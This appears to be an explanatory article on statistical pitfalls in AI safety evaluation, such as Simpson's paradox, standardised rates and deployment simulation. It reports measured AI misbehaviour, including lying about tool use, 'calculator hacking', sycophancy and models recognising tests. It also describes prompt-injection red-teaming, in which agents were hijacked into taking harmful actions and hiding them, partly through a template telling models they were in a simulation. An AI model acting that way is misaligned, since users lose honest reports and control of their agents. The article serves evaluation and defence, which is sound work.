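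More training for Fable 5.1 would not have prevented any of those successful attacks. The developer could instead use a newer model as the fallback, divert fewer harmless requests or add protection to the fallback. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact. A customer choosing a coding agent still needs the 9.26% figure, because an attack that succeeds through the fallback does the same damage.

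The split doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is the stronger model, because the classifier decided which requests each model would face. If it diverted the most dangerous attacks, Fable 5.1 faced the easier ones. The results for Opus 5 suggest that the choice of requests matters. Opus 4.8, the fallback for both models, answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. Even if all the successful attacks were on those requests, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was at most 4.7%, about half the rate on requests diverted from Fable 5.1. The attacker may also have adapted differently to the two systems, which could have contributed to the difference.

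The 369 requests may also have come from very few scenarios. At 200 attempts per scenario, two would be enough if each attempt was one request. The attacker never succeeded in nine of the 40 scenarios, so Fable 5.1's perfect record could reflect a couple of scenarios in which the attacker would have failed whichever model answered.

The card's other tests help here. Where the table says "about", the number comes from combining the published percentages with the number of attempts.

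| Test | Requests or attempts diverted | Success against a fallback | Success against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | about 88% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Browser | 16% | 21 of about 176 | 8 of about 924 |
| Computer use | 10% | 1 of about 280 | 1 of about 2,520 |
| Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 | 4 of 5,471 |

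The result with the stronger attacker is much better evidence. That attacker succeeded against the fallback in 38 of the 40 scenarios, leaving only 400 attempts in the other two, so most of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered must have come from those 38. The browser test supports the same conclusion, since attacks succeeded about 12% of the time against the fallbacks and 0.9% of the time against Fable 5.1. However, the browser attacks had originally worked on Opus 4.7, so they may have been especially effective against the closely related Opus 4.8.

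On Gray Swan's fixed set, the two routes failed about equally often, at 0.06% and 0.07%, and Anthropic concludes that the fallback doesn't reduce robustness on this benchmark. But the two routes handled different mixes of work. About half of the coding runs went to the fallback, compared with under a tenth of the computer-use runs, where most of the successful attacks occurred. Fable 5.1 therefore handled more of the work on which attacks tended to succeed, and five successes are too few to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the surface.

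The best check would be to give both models the same requests with the classifier switched off. In the speech-recognition study that Barocas and colleagues cite, Black and white speakers read the same words, so the researchers could be fairly sure the systems had trouble with the sound of the speech and not the choice of words. Anthropic could run this check on Fable 5.1 internally, but outside testers can't, because Anthropic now requires them to leave the blocking classifiers on.

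Evaluators can't divide results by component unless they know which component answered. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes this difficulty with the earlier Fable 5. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches to the fallback model in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Some wanted a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone, and others wanted a "practical" score that included fallbacks and refusals. Reporting only a pure score has the same flaw as testing a face identifier only on detected faces. The problem remains with the current model, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page says that many flagged cybersecurity and biology queries still go to less capable models.

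### Pathways found after the test

A developer might object that anyone who slices the data finely enough will find a bad subgroup. This is true even of Model A's safest pathway, which had 8 failures in 8,000 file and code tasks. If someone sorted those tasks at random into 80 groups of 100, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one group had two or more failures. That group's failure rate would be at least 2%, over the committee's limit, purely by chance. An analyst who tried several ways of slicing the data would be even more likely to find such a group.

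Naming the pathways, such as files, browsing and desktop control, before the test largely answers the objection that the evaluators searched through 80 groups for the worst one. But this works only if the list is short. Someone who named all 80 random groups in advance would still have a 30% chance of a false alarm. Barocas and colleagues distinguish confirmatory evaluations, which test a stated hypothesis and can provide conclusive evidence, from exploratory ones, which can't. They think confirmatory evaluations are most feasible with a few important groups and few other factors that could affect the results. More pathways require more tests or a stricter standard for raising the alarm.

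Exploration is still worthwhile because it might find a weakness nobody had thought to test. Mitchell and colleagues suggested research into software that would discover groups automatically. Suppose Model A's evaluators noticed afterwards that 20 of its 25 desktop failures involved calendar apps. They could write 300 new calendar tasks and calculate the rate from those alone. Including the original 20 failures would bias the result, because they were the reason for choosing the pathway.

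A developer can also divide the data in a way that excuses a bad result. The Fable 5.1 split deserves scrutiny because Anthropic uses it to explain why its new model appeared less robust than Opus 5, and the explanation favours the new model. The strongest evidence against this concern is that the same pattern appeared with another attacker and many more requests.

Decision-makers can sometimes act on exploratory evidence. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known evaluations of this type as exploratory, yet follow-up work found that Gender Shades prompted the companies responsible to address the disparities. If Model A's calendar failures had deleted people's appointments, the committee could reasonably have disabled calendar access while the evaluators ran the 300 new tasks.

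## Checking whether pooling reverses a comparison

Suppose the committee is also considering a rival agent, Model B. A different team tested it on 10,000 tasks of the same three kinds, but half were desktop tasks because that team cared most about desktop control.

| Pathway | Model A failures | Model A rate | Model B failures | Model B rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | 8 of 8,000 | 0.1% | 1 of 2,000 | 0.05% |
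| Web browsing | 15 of 1,500 | 1% | 24 of 3,000 | 0.8% |
| Desktop control | 25 of 500 | 5% | 200 of 5,000 | 4% |
| All tasks | 48 of 10,000 | 0.48% | 225 of 10,000 | 2.25% |

Model B fails less often in every pathway, but its pooled rate is nearly five times Model A's. A committee that saw only the bottom row would approve Model A and reject Model B, which is at more than twice the 1% limit. (If it checked each pathway, it would object to desktop control in both models, and more strongly in Model A.)

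This is Simpson's paradox, since the order reverses in every pathway. The statistician Edward Simpson described the effect in 1951. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, notes that Simpson didn't consider it a paradox, and that the name dates only from the 1970s. The reversal is logically consistent, but it surprises people because they expect an overall rate to be the simple average of the group rates and forget that the groups differ in size.

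Pooling can reverse a comparison only if the two models had different mixes of tasks and some pathways have higher failure rates than others. If the mixes were the same, each pathway would have the same weight for both models, so the model with the lower rate in every pathway would also have the lower average. If every pathway had the same failure rate, the mix wouldn't matter. Even when both conditions hold, the comparison reverses only if the better model's mix was harder by enough to outweigh its lower failure rate in each pathway.

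In this example, the difference in task mix affects the pooled rates far more than the difference in performance. On Model A's mix of tasks, Model B's pooled rate (called a standardised rate) would be 0.80 × 0.05% + 0.15 × 0.8% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.36%, which is 0.12 percentage points lower than Model A's. Model B's actual mix raises that rate by 1.89 percentage points.

A smaller difference in task mix would also reverse the comparison. If Model B had the same ratio of file tasks to browsing tasks as Model A, it would look worse once desktop tasks made up more than about 8% of its tasks, compared with 5% of Model A's.

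More testing in the same proportions wouldn't correct the pooled comparison either. The gap between the pooled rates is already far too large to be luck, and if both teams ran ten times as many tasks, the misleading comparison would only look more certain. With these numbers, Model B's lead within each pathway could easily be luck. For example, it had one file failure, which is hard to distinguish from the two expected at Model A's rate.

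A reviewer should start by comparing the two models' mixes of pathways. If the mixes match, pooling can't reverse a result that holds in every pathway. If they differ, the reviewer needs the pathway-specific rates for both models.

### Admissions, kidney stones and Covid-19

The most famous example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell analysed in 1975. In the six departments that Charpentier tabulates, the university admitted 44.5% of the men who applied (1,198 of 2,691) and 30.4% of the women (557 of 1,835), but women had the higher admission rate in four departments. The two least selective departments, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants, received 51% of the men's applications but only 7% of the women's. Bickel and colleagues concluded that the data, when properly pooled, showed a small bias in favour of women.

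The Berkeley admissions data aren't a strict case of Simpson's paradox, because men had slightly higher admission rates in the other two departments. In Charpentier's strict example, Sweden had a lower death rate than Costa Rica at every age but a higher one overall, at 9.29 deaths per thousand people against 8.12. The overall comparison reversed because Costa Rica's population was younger, with half under 20.

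The standard medical example is a comparison of kidney-stone treatments that Charig and colleagues published in the *British Medical Journal* in 1986. Open surgery succeeded for 93% of patients with small stones (81 of 87) and 73% of those with large ones (192 of 263). A keyhole procedure did worse for both groups, at 87% (234 of 270) and 69% (55 of 80). But its overall success rate was higher, at 83% against 78%, because most of its patients had small stones. A hospital choosing by the overall rate would have picked the treatment that did worse for both groups.

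*Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) compares early Covid-19 figures for Italy and China, which follow the same pattern. A case fatality rate is the share of confirmed cases that end in death.

| Age | Italy: share of cases | Italy: fatality rate | China: share of cases | China: fatality rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 40% | 0.1% | 69% | 0.6% |
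| 60–69 | 18% | 2.5% | 19% | 3.6% |
| 70–79 | 22% | 6.4% | 9% | 8.0% |
| 80 and over | 19% | 13.2% | 3% | 14.8% |
| All ages | 100% | 4.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

In the original ten-year age groups, Italy's rate was lower in all but the youngest, where neither country recorded a death. Italy's population is older than China's, and von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that testing may also have contributed, because a country that tests mainly older people will have more of them in its denominator.

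The reversal did not last. The Italian figures ran to March 9, 2020, and by March 12 the country's fatality rates for people in their seventies and for those over 80 had passed the Chinese figures from February. By late May, Italy's overall rate was 13.7%. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that Italy began to do worse than China at equal ages in mid-March, around the time the health system reportedly collapsed in parts of the country. Deaths also come some time after diagnosis, so fatality rates measured early in a fast-growing outbreak are too low, which probably explains some of Italy's apparent advantage.

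### Tesla's crash rates

A difference in mix can also exaggerate an advantage without reversing it. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly crash rates for cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and for cars driven manually. Between July 2018 and March 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot averaged 43% lower than the rate for manual driving with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

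Drivers use Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are rarer. In *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, Goodall (2023) estimated that freeways accounted for 93% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles. Tesla didn't publish separate crash rates by road type, so Goodall used a ratio from a national study of 3,500 drivers, who crashed about twice as often per mile off the freeway as on it.

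In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Tesla reported 23.9 Autopilot crashes per 100 million miles. With Goodall's ratio, that implies about 22 on freeways and 45 on other roads. Reweighting those rates to the national study's mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads gives 38.6. The same calculation raises the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5. Reweighting cut Autopilot's average advantage over all 11 quarters from 43% to 10%, and in two quarters it made Autopilot's crash rate higher than the manual rate.

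Goodall also adjusted for age, since few Tesla owners are in the youngest age group, which crashes most. This raised the estimated crash rates for both Autopilot and manual driving by about 11%, so it affects comparisons between Teslas and other cars but not between Autopilot and manual driving.

The 10% is a rough estimate. The road shares came from a study of 28 cars, much of it around Boston, and Goodall had to treat every road with a speed limit of 55 mph or more as a freeway. The method also applies one ratio to both kinds of driving, so it couldn't detect a system that was better than people on freeways and worse elsewhere.

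In January 2023, Tesla merged two comparison groups it had previously reported separately, manual driving with and without active safety features, and revised its past figures. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (Goodall, 2023) compares the old and new versions. For the first quarter of 2021, the manual rates had been 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 102.2 without them. The merged rate was 101.6. Autopilot's advantage for that quarter rose from 51% (against manual driving with the features) to 79%, mostly because the comparison group had changed.

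The merged rate should have been much closer to 48.8, because drivers rarely turn these features off. When researchers checked cars arriving at service departments, 93% of front crash prevention systems were on. In seven of the 11 quarters, the merged rate was higher than both rates it replaced, which is impossible for a weighted average of the two. Tesla said it had also removed duplicate events, invalid mileage and crashes in which no airbag or other restraint deployed, so corrections explain part of the change. Goodall couldn't determine what explained the rest.

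Tesla has since published more useful data in *Article 39*, a collection of statistics supporting its request for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable system that still requires an attentive driver. *Article 39* includes miles and collisions by road type in North America from January to October 2025. The rates below are for major collisions, in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, and the manual figures are for cars with active safety features.

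| Road | Share of FSD miles | FSD collisions per million miles | Share of manual miles | Manual collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 0.12 | 46% | 0.21 |
| Arterial | 11% | 0.14 | 10% | 0.46 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 0.38 | 33% | 0.76 |
| Local access | 4% | 0.60 | 11% | 1.00 |
| All roads | 100% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.51 |

FSD had the lower rate on every type of road, so pooling doesn't reverse the comparison, but it overstates FSD's advantage. The pooled rate for FSD is 61% lower than for manual driving. If FSD had been used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would be about 48% lower.

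This is much better evidence than Goodall had, because it uses actual collision counts for each type of road. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving. The FSD rate also describes a system with a human ready to take over, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone.

Tesla's comparison with the average US vehicle is weaker. Federal data don't separate highway collisions from others the way Tesla does, so Tesla estimated the split from its own manually driven cars. The resulting "US" highway rate therefore can't show whether other cars crash in a different pattern from Teslas. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman doubts the baseline because it shows crashes as almost three times as frequent off the highway, whereas federal figures put fatality rates 1.92 times higher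 for rural driving. Those figures measure different things, so they don't prove the baseline wrong. Koopman's stronger point is that outsiders can't tell from Tesla's published data which roads it counts as highways.

In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to examine Tesla's claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They objected that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a federal count of crashes in which a vehicle was towed, which includes many less severe ones. They also want NHTSA to collect mileage and road type, because it currently requires companies to report crashes but not miles. So Santoro's view that the denominator problem largely disappears for autonomous vehicles holds for California's mileage reports but not for the federal crash reports.

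### Choosing between the two tables

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, argues that whether to trust the pooled rates or the pathway-specific ones depends on what caused what. A committee can't work this out from the arithmetic alone. Analysts should split the data by a factor that influenced both which system handled a case and how the case turned out, but not by a factor that the system itself changed.

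The size of a kidney stone influenced both which treatment the patient received and how likely it was to work. The treatment couldn't have changed the stone's initial size, so it makes sense to compare patients with similar stones. But if a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing only patients who had the same blood pressure after treatment would hide the drug's benefit.

Model B's test resembles the kidney stone example because the team decided how many desktop tasks to include before the model did anything, and desktop tasks are harder. The committee should therefore compare the models within each pathway, where Model B is better. The same reasoning applies in deployment if customers give their hardest jobs to the model they consider more capable. That model may fail more often overall because its jobs are harder.

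Now suppose that both models received the same 10,000 tasks and could choose whether to complete each one by writing code, using a browser or controlling the desktop. Model A chose code for 8,000 tasks, while Model B chose desktop control for 5,000. The numbers in the table could be the same as before, but Model A is now better because it failed 48 times on the same tasks where Model B failed 225 times. Splitting the results by pathway would hide the effect of Model B choosing the riskiest method so often.

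The split would still help Model B's developer, who could train the model to use code more often. But splitting by something the system changed answers a narrower question. Von Kügelgen and colleagues deliberately do this with Covid-19 fatality rates, which they split by age. In their analysis, a patient's country influences the outcome partly through the age of the people who test positive there and partly through other factors, such as hospital capacity. To isolate the other factors, they calculate what would have happened to China's cases at Italy's age-specific fatality rates. With the early March figures, about 1.5% would have died instead of 2.3%. That comparison helps someone judge how well the two countries cared for patients, but it doesn't give the risk for a typical confirmed case in Italy, which was 4.4%.

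Berkeley is similar, because applicants' sex may have influenced which department they applied to. The department figures are the right ones for checking whether admissions committees treated men and women equally, but they can't show whether something earlier had steered women away from the departments that admitted the most people.

Anthropic's analysis of Fable 5.1, which splits the results by which model answered, has the same limitation, because the safety filter that selected the model is part of the product.

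Some factors belong to both categories. A conversation may be long because the user has a complicated problem or because the chatbot keeps it going. Splitting by length would hide any harm the chatbot causes by prolonging conversations, and not splitting would count its users' difficult problems against it. Evaluators can avoid both problems by giving both models the same starting problems or by assigning users to models at random. They could also split by how complicated the problem was at the start, since the chatbot can't have influenced that.

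Even after a sensible split, splitting the results further may reverse the comparison again. Model A failed 20 of its 100 Spanish desktop tasks and 5 of its 400 desktop tasks in other languages. Suppose Model B failed 25 of 100 Spanish desktop tasks and 175 of 4,900 in other languages. Model B would be worse both in Spanish (25% against 20%) and in other languages (3.6% against 1.25%), although it is better on desktop tasks overall (4% against 5%). Von Kügelgen and colleagues had to assume that no hidden factor influenced more than one of the things they measured, and they call that a strong assumption. Anyone who uses a split to compare two systems makes a similar assumption.

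### Claimed reversals in language-model tests

Developers usually compare language models on the same set of questions. If every answer is counted, each model's results cover the same mix of questions, so pooling can't cause a true reversal. Most of the examples that researchers have described as Simpson's paradox or as reversals are not true reversals.

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small open models to show less gender bias, then checked whether the training had affected other biases. They used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about groups that people often stereotype. Half of the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is that there isn't enough information. The other half supply the missing information, which the model should use.

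After the training, pooled accuracy rose for every model on every type of bias. But accuracy on the ambiguous half of the questions about physical appearance fell in all three models.

| Physical appearance questions | Ambiguous: before and after | With enough information: before and after | Pooled: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8%, 77.8% | 47.3%, 72.5% | 68.7%, 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6%, 43.3% | 68.0%, 88.2% | 62.8%, 65.7% |
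| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1%, 85.7% | 66.9%, 75.6% | 77.5%, 80.7% |

The result that Paraschou and colleagues link to Simpson's paradox is an example of masking, in which a good average hides a bad subgroup. Accuracy rose in one half and fell in the other. The two halves are the same size, so the pooled figure rose because the gain was larger than the loss. In a reversal, accuracy would have fallen in both halves while the pooled figure rose. Masking can happen with a single model and a single test, as it did with Model A's desktop tasks.

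In a true reversal caused by the test mix, the pooled result is misleading and the developer can disregard it. In the bias study, however, the overall improvement was real. Llama became better at using evidence about people's appearance, but it also became more likely to guess when it had none. A developer would have to decide whether that trade-off was acceptable, but couldn't see it from the pooled figure alone.

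The size of the harm also depends on the denominator. The published percentages match the published counts only if answers in the wrong format are left out. Mistral gave 31 such answers to the 788 ambiguous questions about appearance before the training, and one afterwards. If these count as failures, its accuracy fell to 78% from 85% rather than from 89%. Leaving them out can also bring back the difference in the mix of questions that a shared test was supposed to prevent, although here the change was too small to matter much.

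Averaging across models can hide as much as averaging across questions. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) reports an experiment with six models, four safety benchmarks and several kinds of scaffold, the software around a model that organises its work. One benchmark measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Averaged across models, each scaffold raised the share of non-sycophantic answers by 2.1 to 2.5 percentage points. But with a scaffold that splits a task into parts and combines the results, Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%.

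Those two changes largely cancelled out. This wasn't a reversal, because the models didn't all move in the same direction, but a company using only Opus 4.6 would still have been wrong to adopt that scaffold based on the average.

The scaffolding study also found that the models' safety rankings reversed depending on the benchmark. That isn't Simpson's paradox either, because it doesn't involve pooling. One model can be better at avoiding bias and another at avoiding sycophancy. The study concludes that no overall safety score built from these benchmarks would be reliable. The estimated reliability was zero, but the confidence interval extended to 0.752, so the data don't rule out a fairly reliable score.

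The scaffolding study also found that five leading models gave safe answers to 83% of BBQ questions in multiple-choice form, but to 99.2% of the same questions when they answered in their own words. The bias study by Paraschou and colleagues used only the multiple-choice form, so the harm they found might be smaller in ordinary conversation.

Neither study contains a true reversal, and there is no reliable estimate of how often reversals occur in evaluations of language models. The historical cases show that reversals happen, but they are famous because they are striking, so they can't be used to estimate how common reversals are. Goodall's reversals, in two of 11 quarters, depend on an assumed ratio between road types.

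Reversals are most likely where the mixes can differ, as in comparisons between tests by different teams, between versions of a benchmark that has gained new scenarios, or between models whose users choose what to ask them. Pooling drug trials can reverse a comparison for the same reason. Masking doesn't require a difference in mix, so a committee should expect to see it more often and should ask for pathway-specific rates even when the same test was used for every model.

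## Weighting the pathways to match real use

The pooled rates for Models A and B, 0.48% and 2.25%, depend on what two teams chose to test, but the committee needs to know how often each model would fail for customers. Suppose records from an earlier product suggest that customers will use the agent for files and code 40% of the time, for web browsing 30% and for desktop control 30%. The evaluators can weight each model's pathway-specific rates by this deployment mix instead of by the test shares.

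Model A: 0.40 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 1% + 0.30 × 5% = 1.84%

Model B: 0.40 × 0.05% + 0.30 × 0.8% + 0.30 × 4% = 1.46%

Model B now has the lower failure rate, as it does in every pathway, but both models exceed the 1% limit, so the committee would release neither as it stands. The committee could release either model without desktop control. If customers kept using the other two pathways in the same proportions, Model A would fail on 0.49% of tasks and Model B on 0.37%.

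These are standardised rates, because both models get the same weights. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces the method to the actuary Neison, who objected in 1844 to a comparison of districts by average age at death. A district with many young people will have a low average age at death however healthy it is. Neison proposed calculating what each district's average would have been with London's mix of ages.

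The choice of weights still matters. The statisticians Pearson and Tocher pointed out in 1915 that different standard populations give different answers, and that there would usually be objections to any of them. Model B has a lower failure rate than Model A on every mix, but suppose it had failed on 0.3% of file tasks instead of 0.05%. Its rate on the 40/30/30 mix would still be lower, at 1.56% against Model A's 1.84%. For a software company whose work was 90% files, 5% browsing and 5% desktop control, its rate would be higher, at 0.51% against 0.39%, though both models would be within the limit. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models, likewise points out that a sensible choice of model for one setting can be a poor choice for another. Evaluators should fix the weights before they see the results, because with results like these, choosing the weights afterwards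 would let them choose which model wins.

Reweighting corrects the mix of pathways but not the mix of cases within each one. If Model A's 500 desktop tasks don't resemble the desktop tasks customers will bring, the 5% is wrong whatever its weight. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful requests with 25 rewordings and found that rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

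Keiding and Clayton describe an older case in which the conclusion was reversed. In Danish records for 1815 to 1870, 341 doctors died. The economist Westergaard calculated that 301 would have died at the national death rates for men of their ages, which made medicine look like an unhealthy profession. When he used separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, the expected number rose to 392, and the doctors looked healthier than their neighbours. They had lived mostly in towns, where death rates were higher, so adjusting for age alone wasn't enough.

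### Splitting the gap between two models

In 1955 the demographer Kitagawa published a way to split the gap between two pooled rates into a part that comes from different rates within categories and a part that comes from different mixes of categories. Model B's pooled failure rate is 1.77 percentage points higher than Model A's. To split this gap, the evaluators calculate the rate effect by multiplying the difference in the models' failure rates on each pathway by the average share of their tests on that pathway, then adding the results. They calculate the mix effect by multiplying the difference in test shares on each pathway by the average of the two failure rates, then adding those results.

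gap = sum of (average share × difference in rates) + sum of (average rate × difference in shares)

| Pathway | Average share | B's rate minus A's | Rate effect | Average rate | B's share minus A's | Mix effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and code | 50% | −0.05 | −0.025 | 0.075% | −60 | −0.045 |
| Web browsing | 22.5% | −0.2 | −0.045 | 0.9% | +15 | +0.135 |
| Desktop control | 27.5% | −1.0 | −0.275 | 4.5% | +45 | +2.025 |
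| Total | | | −0.345 | | | +2.115 |

Model B's pooled failure rate is 1.77 points higher than Model A's. Its better performance lowered the rate by 0.345 points relative to Model A's, but its harder test mix raised it by 2.115 points, nearly all from desktop control.

Averaging the shares treats the two models alike. Model B's advantage is 0.12 points on Model A's mix and 0.57 points on its own, which has ten times the share of desktop tasks. The midpoint, 0.345, is also the difference between the two standardised rates when the average mix supplies the weights (1.65% and 1.305%). *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) uses that equivalence to extend the method to life expectancy. Other analysts prefer to report the interaction between rates and mix separately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses a three-part version for its main results.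 For Models A and B, it would give −0.12 for rates, +2.34 for mix and −0.45 for the interaction, which Kitagawa's two-part version divides equally between rates and mix.

Rodríguez's *Rates and Standardization* gives a real example in which Sweden had 10.5 deaths per thousand people and Kazakhstan had 7.4, although death rates were higher in Kazakhstan at every age. Sweden's older population added 7.63 deaths per thousand to the gap, and its lower death rates at each age subtracted 4.51, leaving 3.12.

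The method can't explain why the rates differ. If Model B's team also wrote harder desktop tasks than Model A's team did, the rate effect understates Model B's advantage.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model in use can sample its real conversations instead of guessing the deployment mix. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced this method as Deployment Simulation, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes it in full. The researchers take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the sample is random, each kind of conversation gets roughly its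 real share, and nobody has to define pathways or weights. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real replies the same way and compare the results.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It checked its forecasts against the real rates in about 700,000 of those conversations, which were with GPT-5.4, the newest of the four. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, coding agents, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the weights match a large part of real use but not all of it.

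The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They replaced these forecasts on April 20, after the release, because they had improved the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were still made without knowing the results. Two later corrections, made after the team had seen the outcomes, both helped the rival methods. The table gives some of the forecasts, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

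| Misbehaviour | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, on calculator hacking, was off by a factor of 21. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web.

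To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the traffic mix both matched the real ones, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. Simulation error explained most of the largest misses. With a perfect simulation, the biggest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For this release, the previous model's traffic was a decent guide to the new model's deployment mix, and the replay software was the bigger source of error. OpenAI thinks it has since fixed the main fault.

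OpenAI's usual tests use hard prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed on 5.7% of the hard prompts about hate, while hateful content appeared in 0.039% of its real replies. The hard prompts were also a poor guide to whether a problem was getting better or worse. Where a real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, failures on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. The simulation predicted that the real rate would fall, and it did, from 35 to 20 per 100,000.

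The simulation had more trouble beating a method that takes much less work, which is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better, so the main registered hypothesis failed. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. A committee most needs to hear about these large changes, but nobody knows before release which categories will have them. For example, the old rate would have missed a tripling in lies about tools. OpenAI says the simulation method has already informed deployment decisions but doesn't give an example.

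Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. A model that can tell might behave better than usual. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. OpenAI had another model imitate the tools when it replayed 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions. When the imitating model had access to the original session and code, a model trying to spot the real session did no better than chance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

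Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues tried a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold using OpenAI's own recent data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found errors about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related misbehaviour than for the rest. The mix of conversations in WildChat probably explains this, since about two thirds of those they sampled had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting.

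Replaying old conversations can't test uses that don't exist yet. If Model A were the first agent to offer desktop control, the old conversations would contain no examples of it, and Williams and colleagues caution against relying on their results when a model gains major new abilities. Replay also can't reliably detect rare harms. OpenAI puts the lowest measurable rate at about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the weights could lower that limit, if the old conversations can trigger the failure at all.

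### When an average is the wrong summary

In 1922 Woodbury, who had used an early form of standardisation to study infant deaths, warned that it gives "satisfactory results only when an average is appropriate". An average isn't appropriate when an attacker can choose the pathway. Desktop tasks might make up 30% of what customers ask Model A to do, but someone trying to hijack it could send every attack through the desktop. If Model A's failure rates were attack success rates, the committee should look at the 5% for desktop tasks, not the 1.84% average. A third model that failed 2% of the time in every pathway would be worse than both A and B on average, but better than both against an attacker who knew their weakest pathways.

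For attacks, the highest failure rate on any pathway is the better summary. For accidents, the average across pathways is better. An attacker who can't reach the weakest pathway, or doesn't know which one it is, will succeed less often than the highest rate suggests. Evaluators can leave out any pathway that attackers have no way to reach, but it is risky to rely on attackers not knowing which pathway is weakest when they can keep trying.

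### A contest in which the attackers chose

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a public red-teaming competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took a harmful action and hid it from the user. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of 271,588 attempts across 41 scenarios, or 3.2%. They could see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634, so the success rate per submission was 12.8%.

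The participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack and how often, so their preferences set the weights in the overall success rate. Success rates were 4.8% for agents using tools such as email, 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. If more people had preferred the email scenarios, the overall rate would probably have been higher, even with the same models and attackers. The overall rate was also lowered by beginners' attempts that had little chance of working, and raised by experts reusing a trick that worked. One template, which persuaded models that they were in a simulated environment, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. One person made all 63 of the successful attacks that used it.

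Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, a 17-fold difference. The difference is less than threefold when counted by scenario, since participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results and Gemini in all 37. Both models were weakest at computer use, where attacks succeeded 1.1% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 16.2% against Gemini, about twice their averages, so an attacker with a free choice would start there.

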